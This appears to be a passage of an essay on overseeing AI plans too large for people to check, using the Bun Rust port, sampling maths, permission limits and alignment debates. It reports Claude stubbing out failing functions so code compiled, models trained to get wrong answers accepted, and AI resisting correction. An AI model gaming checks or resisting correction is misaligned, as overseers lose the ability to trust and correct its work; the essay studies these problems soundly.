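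The main check was Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons on each of three operating systems. The tests were written in a different language from Bun, so they could run on both versions. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

By July, he and his colleagues had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, while Rust drops the whole check, including the instruction, from the version that users receive. An important update was lost this way, although the developers' own version worked.

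Another fault came from a placeholder value that Claude had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. A million comparisons had not revealed the problem, but a person who happened to read that line might have spotted it at once, because a comment marked the value as temporary.

Work also continued after the code was merged. The first stable release came about three months later, on 20 August (Sumner et al., *Bun 1.4*, 2026). Meanwhile, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found that the queue of proposed changes from Bun's bot grew from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later counted over 5,000 open proposals and complained of repeatedly missed release dates. The port wasn't the only reason for the delay, since the release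 contained many new features, but it clearly led to much more work than the 11 days spent writing it.

Some users then had to change their own programs. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log, lists four things that broke after the upgrade. In one, a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned only one piece. At least some of these changes were deliberate, so they aren't faults in the port. But they show that Bun's tests checked for what Bun's developers wanted, which wasn't always what this user needed.

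Tests of behaviour also can't show whether code will be easy to maintain. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) says he had long been unhappy with the quality of Bun's code. He isn't a neutral judge, because he created Zig, which had just lost one of its best-known users. Still, a faithful translation keeps the original's weaknesses, and Sumner found that the port had copied a mistake from the old Zig code.

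The port is good evidence that one person can responsibly approve far more work than they can read. Claude Code switched to the new version in June, and Sumner reported that hardly anyone noticed. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, points to an engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely strong set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it would work. The old program also showed what the new one should do in almost any situation. A principal usually has nothing comparable to check a new plan against. People who treat passing tests as proof also miss a lot, as the experiments with coding agents showed.

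### Reading a sample

A principal can also read some of the steps, chosen at random. If a share *p* of the steps are bad and the principal reads *n* of them, then in a long plan

chance of reading at least one bad step ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps and the principal reads 100.

| Bad steps in the plan | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
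| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Reading a random sample of steps is a quick way to find common faults. If 3% of the steps are bad, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them 95% of the time, even if the plan has a million steps. But sampling is almost useless against a rare disaster. If a plan has 10,000 steps and only one is bad, the principal would have to read 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

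Even if all 100 sampled steps are good, the plan could quite easily contain 200 bad ones. These figures also assume that the reader recognises every bad step. A reader who recognises half of them would notice a 3% fault rate only 78% of the time.

Auditors improve the odds by making larger items more likely to be checked. Suppose a plan makes 10,000 payments worth $10 million in total, and one of them sends $2 million to a fraudster. A random sample of 100 payments has a 1% chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks 100 dollars at random from the $10 million and checks the payment each dollar belongs to, each pick has a 20% chance of selecting the fraudulent payment, so the auditor is almost certain to find it.

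Sampling a plan's steps by dollar value works when the dangerous steps look large. The lost pension top-up would be a payment of zero, so an auditor using this method could never select it.

### Limits, permissions and undo periods

Instead of checking the steps, a principal can limit how much damage they could do, as regulators do with trading programs. Suppose the charity's director lets an AI handle supplier contracts on these terms:

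- It may spend up to $50,000 a month in total.
- It may use only suppliers on an approved list.
- The charity must be able to cancel any contract within 30 days at no cost.
- It must ask before it deletes records, shares staff data or changes anyone's pay or benefits.

The director can read these rules in under 20 seconds, and they apply to every step the AI takes, including steps nobody has thought of yet. Under the last rule, the AI would also have brought the pension question to the director, provided it recognised the top-up as a benefit.

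In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) call a set of permissions like this a *behavioral envelope*. In their design, software outside the agents checks each important action against the envelope and pauses at set points for a person to answer, so the principal doesn't have to rely on an agent to restrain itself. Their prototype demonstrates some of the main mechanisms, so enforcing an envelope is feasible. Writing a good envelope may be harder. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than people who judged every action individually.

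Similar ideas have wide support. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its job requires), human oversight, and the ability of people to interrupt agents. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the practices behind these principles are much better established than others. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

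How closely to review each step should depend on the harm it could do. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests judging a software change by its "blast radius", or what happens if it breaks, along with how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. If nobody decides which changes to review closely, what gets reviewed tends to depend on how overloaded the reviewers are. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers showing that the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31% as teams used more AI. No one had chosen to stop reviewing those changes, and nothing suggests that they were the safest ones. As Osmani points out, the company behind the data sells products in this market, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

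A sensible rule would have people review only the steps that can't be reversed. At the rate that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in coding sessions, a plan with 10,000 steps would have about 32 irreversible steps. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes would take five hours and 20 minutes, while spending two minutes on every step in the plan would take about 333 hours.

### How harmless steps add up

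An AI can stay inside every limit and still do something the principal would never have approved. Suppose a charity lets its AI change any department's budget by up to 3% at a time without asking. If the AI cuts the youth programme by 2% every month, no single cut needs approval, but after a year the programme has lost more than a fifth of its money. If the limit applied to the total change from January's budget, the AI would need the director's approval for the second cut.

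Limits on individual agents can also add up. Ten agents that may each spend $50,000 a month can spend $500,000 between them, so the charity needs a limit on the total as well.

Undo periods have the same weakness. The charity may have 30 days to cancel its new payroll contract, but if the old supplier deletes the staff records after 14 days, cancelling later than that won't let the charity return to the old supplier. The charity would also notice within 30 days if staff hadn't been paid, but it would take much longer to notice a lost pension top-up.

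### What nobody thought to write down

All four methods check a plan against something that somebody wrote down or decided to look for. Suppose the charity has 220 employees, and the director, who hasn't heard of the top-up, uses each method on the payroll plan.

| Method | What the director asks for | Does it find the lost top-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Nobody's monthly pay goes down | No, because the top-up goes into a pension fund and isn't part of monthly pay |
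| Testing | The old and new systems give the same results for one month | Yes, if the comparison includes pension payments |
| Sampling | Somebody compares 20 employees' new terms with their contracts | About two times in three |
| Limits | The AI spends no more than last year | No, because the plan saves money |

The proof could be valid and still not help. The test does better because it compares the plan with the old system, which contains a promise that the director doesn't know about. Bun's tests had a similar advantage because they recorded years of decisions that Sumner would never have thought to list for Claude.

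This suggests a useful standing rule: list everything that will be different afterwards, apart from the changes the principal asked for. The director could then see the top-up on the list without already knowing it existed. The rule works best for plans that are supposed to change very little. A plan to reorganise the whole charity might produce thousands of differences, too many for the director to read. The list would also leave out things that ought to change but stay the same.

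Even a written check can differ from what its writer wanted. At one stage of the port, Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile. Claude achieved this partly by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped. He recognised the problem because he knew what working code looked like, and the test suite would have failed later anyway. A principal approving an unfamiliar plan may have neither that knowledge nor a later test. A more capable AI may also find more ways to meet the wording of a specification without doing what the principal wanted, including some the principal could never have anticipated.

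### A policy, a merger and a medical programme

Some plans are hard to specify because people disagree about what would count as success. Suppose a city asks an AI to cut its waiting list for public housing by a third. The AI could do this by removing everyone who doesn't answer a letter. The city can forbid that, but it must still decide whether a family in a hostel counts as housed, and whether a large family should go ahead of someone who has waited longer. Councillors are elected partly to argue about such questions, so an AI that answers them itself so that the plan can be checked has made a political decision for the councillors.

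A merger's aim may be clear, but its success depends on what people do later. Software can confirm that the figures add up, that the combined company's debt stays within its lenders' limits, and that somebody has listed every contract a customer could cancel after the sale, but it can't confirm that the best engineers will stay. The companies can't try out the merger for a month, and sampling doesn't help with a single decision. They can agree on a fee for withdrawing before the deal closes, but separating them afterwards could cost more than the merger was worth.

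A medical programme is easier to check in stages. Suppose a country plans to offer 5 million people a scan that uses an injected dye. If a trial on 3,000 people finds no severe reactions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 5,000 severe reactions nationwide. If the government started with 100,000 people and none had a severe reaction, the likely maximum for the whole programme would fall to about 150. The government could also stop early if the first results were bad.

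Suppose a plan proposes scanning 5 million people for a disease that 1% of them have, and the scan finds 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The programme would find 45,000 cases and give 247,500 healthy people a false alarm. Statisticians can check both numbers, but they can't calculate whether finding those cases is worth that many false alarms. A health minister with ten minutes for the whole plan should probably spend most of them on that question.

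## If the person cannot check the plan, whose wishes does the AI follow?

A health minister with ten minutes to review a plan can focus on the right question only if somebody has already identified it. If nobody has time to read the plan, the AI has to identify the question, so it needs some idea of what the minister cares about before it asks. For everything it doesn't ask about, the AI has only its own guess about what the minister wants.

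Limited attention makes intent alignment more like value alignment. The simplest way for an intent-aligned AI to find out what its principal wants is to ask. But if the principal only has time to answer questions about a tiny part of a plan, the AI needs a good model of what the principal would value on reflection, which is much the same model a value-aligned AI needs.

### Ten questions for 10,000 choices

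Suppose a plan contains 10,000 choices, and the charity's director would care about five of them. The AI scores each choice by how likely it is to matter and asks the director about every choice that scores above a threshold. If this filter catches 95% of the important choices and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the AI asks about 205 questions, and about 200 of them are a waste of time. At a minute per question, the director would spend nearly three and a half hours answering them all.

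A director with ten minutes can answer about ten questions. To stay within that limit and still catch 95% of the important choices, the filter can wrongly flag only 0.05% of the unimportant ones, which is 40 times fewer. Raising the threshold isn't enough, because the filter would then also miss more of the important choices.

| Filter | Important choices caught | Questions raised | Chance that all five reach the director |
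|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 205 | 77% |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 66% | 8 | 12% |
| Better filter | 95% | 10 | 77% |

(The second row assumes that the scores of important and unimportant choices follow bell curves of the same width. The last column assumes that the filter misses each choice independently.)

To filter its questions better, the AI has to know more about this director. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that it would guess wrong about the pension top-up, which the director would count as a $30,000 harm, and a 40% chance that it would choose the wrong payslip design, which the director would count as a $50 harm. The expected losses are $300 and $20, so it should ask about the pension first, even though it is much less sure about the payslips. It can get this order right only if it already knows roughly how much the director would mind each mistake.

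The AI's guesses about what the person wants are also least reliable on the choices it fails to ask about. If the AI doesn't realise the director would care about the top-up, it won't raise it and won't try to keep it.

Larger plans make it harder to select which choices the person should review. If the person has time for ten questions about a plan with 100,000 choices, and five of those choices matter, the filter can wrongly flag only five of the others, or about 0.005%. If 50 matter, even a perfect filter has to leave 40 of them to the AI, unless one question can settle several.

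An AI that fills in the rest as best it can is still intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what the director wants. The director can also overrule it, which a fully value-aligned AI might not allow. The argument is only that an intent-aligned AI needs to know nearly as much about the director's values as a value-aligned one does.

The director has probably never expressed a view on most of the 10,000 choices, so the AI has to rely on what charity directors, or people in general, usually want. Its developer's preferences can also affect the choices. AI safety researcher Seth Herd points out in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) that developers train models to follow instructions, but also to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Where the director's instructions don't cover a choice, the rest of that training may determine what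 the AI does.

### Approval that nobody has to give

Christiano proposed an *approval-directed agent* in 2014. For each possible action, the agent estimates how highly a person would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent only predicts the ratings, so nobody has to produce them. If each of the 10,000 choices deserved three hours' thought, rating them all would take the director about 15 working years.

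The rating scale an overseer uses can change what an AI does, as one of Christiano's examples shows. An agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes its overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a short detour 0.999 when the bridge is safe, because it adds only a few minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and the agent takes it. A plain "approve" or "refuse" is like the first kind of rating, since it doesn't show the AI how bad a mistake would be.

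Christiano expected that if the overseer of an agent with this design rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work but wouldn't turn against anyone. That looks a little optimistic now, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on the approval of hurried people, the models became better at getting wrong answers accepted. But those models learned from the ratings people actually gave, while Christiano's agent aims for the ratings they would give after proper thought.

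Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* states that standard more fully: the agent should pick the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". This comes close to value alignment. One difference is that the agent predicts ratings of actions, not only of their results. If the agent could get the charity a better contract by lying to the supplier, the director might like the contract but would presumably rate the lie badly, so the agent wouldn't lie.

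Under Christiano's 2018 definition, an AI that drops the pension top-up in good faith is still aligned, because its motive is right. He also expected an aligned AI to decide when to ask the person, by weighing how important the decision is, how sure it is of the answer and how annoying the question would be. But his definition doesn't require the AI to be good at deciding this.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that Christiano's definition moves urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, from "alignment" to "competence", where they seem less important. Christiano still thought these problems were separate from alignment, but agreed that a definition shouldn't settle which problems are more urgent. Dai's objection is stronger for larger plans, because more of the outcome then depends on what the AI knows about its principal.

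### Do what I mean, and check

Herd thinks developers should aim for a more modest goal than giving AI human values. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd proposes an AI whose central goal is to do what its principal means and to check before doing anything consequential. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason and learn about any subject.) The AI would have to learn what people usually mean by their instructions, but not what they want in any deeper sense.

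Herd's model for the AI is a good employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee doesn't raise them by taking customers from the company's other product. Even if the employee is certain that the boss longs for a holiday, they ask before arranging a month of cover. They also don't spend the whole budget on a new European division before the boss has seen the plan.

The holiday example supports Herd's distinction, because the employee knows what the boss wants and still leaves the decision to the boss. The sales example supports it less, because the instruction doesn't mention the other product, so the employee has to know that the boss cares about the company's total sales. Likewise, an AI told to "find a cheaper payroll supplier" can't tell from the instruction whether it may save money by cutting pensions.

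A reader of Herd's 2025 post similarly objected that if the AI must do what people mean instead of what they say, following instructions perfectly may amount to sharing their values. Herd agreed that perfect instruction-following would require understanding those values perfectly, but called instruction-following "much more fault-tolerant" because the principal can explain further and the AI can ask questions.

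That is a good reply as long as there is time to explain and ask. If the AI can ask ten questions, it can check one choice in ten in a plan with 100 choices, but only one in 1,000 in a plan with 10,000. Herd also wrote that even one failure to follow instructions in a thousand is intuitively far too many, and at that rate a plan with 10,000 choices would contain about ten failures.

Another reader gave the example of someone who keeps trying to quit smoking. This person may not really want to smoke, in which case every cigarette is a mistake, or they may want to smoke, in which case the attempts to quit are the mistake. It is just as hard to tell what a director wants if they always say that staff come first but always pick the cheapest contract. An AI that can't ask has to decide whether the director's words or choices show their real preference, and skill with language won't settle that.

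### Seeing too little, or too much

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai responds to Christiano's plan to build up capable AI from many small human judgments (iterated amplification). Dai questions whether overseers who see only small pieces of each task can teach an AI to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it tries to be helpful and keeps people in control.

Dai compares the problem with translation. A good translator has a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when reading a whole sentence in context. If they see one fragment at a time, they can't apply it and may not even notice that a phrase is ambiguous. Dai argues that helping someone is similar, because it means forming a picture of the person, working out what the request really means, respecting their morals and leaving them in charge. People do much of this without knowing how,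 so an overseer who sees only fragments will tend to interpret requests too literally.

Showing the overseer more creates a different danger. Dai suspects that human judgment works well only in fairly familiar situations, much as an image classifier can fail on pictures unlike its training data. Even while sincerely trying to help, a powerful AI might put people in situations so new that they can't get sensible answers from their values, or make wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people should often be able to recognize through careful reasoning when they are out of their depth, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai thought reasoning and intuition could still err in the same direction.

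A good filter makes this worry more serious. It lets the AI settle every question that resembles the director's past decisions, so the ten questions that remain are the least like them. The director has about a minute for each, and the AI chooses the wording.

In the comments, Dai asked Christiano why his approach wouldn't just "collapse into value learning". Christiano distinguished two questions an AI might try to answer: which action is best according to a given set of values, and what it should do given that those values are its best guess about the user. The second question lets the AI find out more, and it should lead the AI to reject any step that stops a "meddlesome human" from interfering. Suppose the AI is 80% sure that the director wouldn't mind losing the top-up. If it is answering the first question, it might just drop the top-up, but if it is answering the second, it has a reason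 to check.

Christiano also told Dai that amplification seemed to him the most plausible way of learning values. He didn't deny that the AI has to learn them, but he claimed it should treat what it has learned as open to correction. This is an important protection if the director has time to correct the AI.

### Spotting the question without knowing the answer

An AI may not need to know the director well to ask good questions. A tax adviser asks new clients whether they plan to sell their home, without knowing whether they should. The AI only needs to know that employers usually want to be told before their staff lose money, not whether this director would give up $18,000 to keep the top-up. This is probably the best reply to the argument, and for a plan with 100 choices, a few general rules of this kind may be enough.

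In a plan with 10,000 choices, general rules flag too many. If they flag 2%, the director still has about 200 questions to answer, and cutting those to ten requires knowing which choices this director would mind most. The AI can combine questions, for example by asking "May I change staff benefits if nobody's total pay falls?" But if one answer covers 20 choices, the AI has to decide which 20 are alike, and the director may see a difference among them that the AI missed.

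A plan with 20 choices of two options each has over a million possible versions, and ten yes-or-no answers from the person can distinguish at most 1,024 of them. Longer answers give the AI more information, but it still has to fill in most of a large plan from what it already believes.

### Staying away from large effects

When the AI is unsure, it can avoid doing anything drastic. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five aims in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and doing the task. The weights on these aims are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing at a higher aim. Nayebi proves that, in a simple game about an off switch, such an agent lets people correct it, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many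 steps and create other agents.

The low-impact aim builds on an earlier method that measures an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. That method requires much less knowledge of human values, but it can miss things that matter only to people. If a robot knocks over a bucket of water, a measure that ignores human preferences gives the same result whether the water is worthless or has great sentimental value. The pension top-up is small and affects only eleven people, so an AI could easily treat it as low-impact.

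Dai asked Shah how an AI could recognise a high-impact action before it knew what people valued. Shah replied that it could start with what people would find crazy and get approval before doing any of it. Most employees, he said, know roughly which decisions need their manager's agreement. He also suggested expanding what the AI does gradually, with a lot of deliberation before any big step. The AI would then mostly keep things as they are, which would help with the top-up because it is already in place.

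It works less well for a plan whose purpose is to change things. Carrying out a merger or halving a housing waiting list always has large effects, so the AI can't avoid them all and still do the job, and it has too few questions to ask about them all. Small effects can also add up, as the monthly cuts to the youth programme did, even if each seems too minor to spend one of the ten questions on.

### Correcting the AI afterwards

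A person can give standing instructions in advance and correct mistakes later, instead of approving everything first. Herd suggests ranking the instructions. The AI's first duty would be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to carry out the latest one. An AI that cared only about its current task would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change it.

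*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a more formal way to remove that reason. The method modifies nearly any goal so that the AI accepts later changes to it, without making the AI worse at its work. The AI predicts its reward as if it could block changes to its goal without giving anything up. Roughly, an AI that judges its options this way gains nothing by actually trying to block changes.

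This would make the AI willing to accept corrections, but somebody still has to notice what needs correcting. Suppose the AI uses the stricter threshold from the table, so that it does not raise about 1.7 important choices in each plan, and it guesses wrong on half of them. Twenty plans a month would then contain 17 important mistakes. If the director notices a third of these, she has about six to correct, which also takes time, and the other 11 remain. The mistake about the top-up would probably go unnoticed until somebody retired.

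Standing instructions also depend on the AI's picture of the person. One of Herd's examples is "check carefully about what I meant before doing anything I might hate". This is sensible, but to follow it, the AI has to know what the person might hate, which is the same thing the filter had to work out.

### Executives already work like this

The head of a large organisation cannot read everything either. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each make 20 choices a day, and its chief executive decides ten of them. That is one choice in 20,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a director who answers ten questions about a 10,000-choice plan. Companies still do roughly what their executives want, so deciding only a small share of the choices doesn't alone make control impossible.

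The comparison does show how much executives depend on other people. Employees make most of the company's choices using their own sense of what is decent, legal and good for the business. They bring that sense to the job, so the executive doesn't have to supply it. This supports the argument from limited attention, because it means delegation on this scale works partly through shared values. Where employees don't share the executive's aims, real authority can pass to them.

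Employees also differ from one another, so if one accountant doesn't think a pension matters, a colleague may object. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An executive may also have watched a manager work for ten years before trusting them with a division, while developers can replace a model within months.

Herd's proposal relies on people being in something like an executive's position. It assumes that AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it over months or years, so that people can supervise at a higher and higher level as it improves. But higher-level instructions leave more for the AI to decide. An AI told to "cut our costs without treating anyone badly" must decide what counts as bad treatment, while "use this supplier" leaves it very little to decide.

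One reader asked Herd what would happen if someone told an instruction-following superintelligence to act on its own and do the right thing. Herd answered that the question was how the AI would understand "the right thing", but that intent alignment grows smoothly into value alignment plus corrigibility if developers get it right enough. On that view, the two aims are stages of one project, and the second stage comes sooner when people lack the attention to check plans.

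### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI, a more extreme version of this question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

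Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). The Straits Times noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. All three companies sell competing AI products, and Anthropic had listed on the stock market the week before, so each leader had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

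Amodei distinguished between AI that governs people, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he said that in many such cases giving AI more freedom is clearly desirable and will save a lot of lives. He added that slowing or stopping some uses of AI may make sense, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own.

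The distinction works well for a car. The passenger chooses the destination, and the law sets the rules of the road. Nobody needs to approve each turn, and everyone soon finds out if the car goes to the wrong place.

It works less well for software that a city uses to allocate housing. Writing the program is a task, but one line of it determines whether a family in a hostel counts as housed, which is a question for councillors. A large program might contain dozens of these decisions among thousands of purely technical ones. To keep AI out of government in Amodei's sense, somebody has to find those lines and take them to the council. This is the filter problem again, except that whoever does the filtering has to predict the wishes of a whole city instead of one director.

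Wang's and Altman's warnings have the same problem. A councillor can have full legal control over the housing program but only ten minutes to look at it, and the AI can't work out which ten questions to bring from the terms "agency" and "control".
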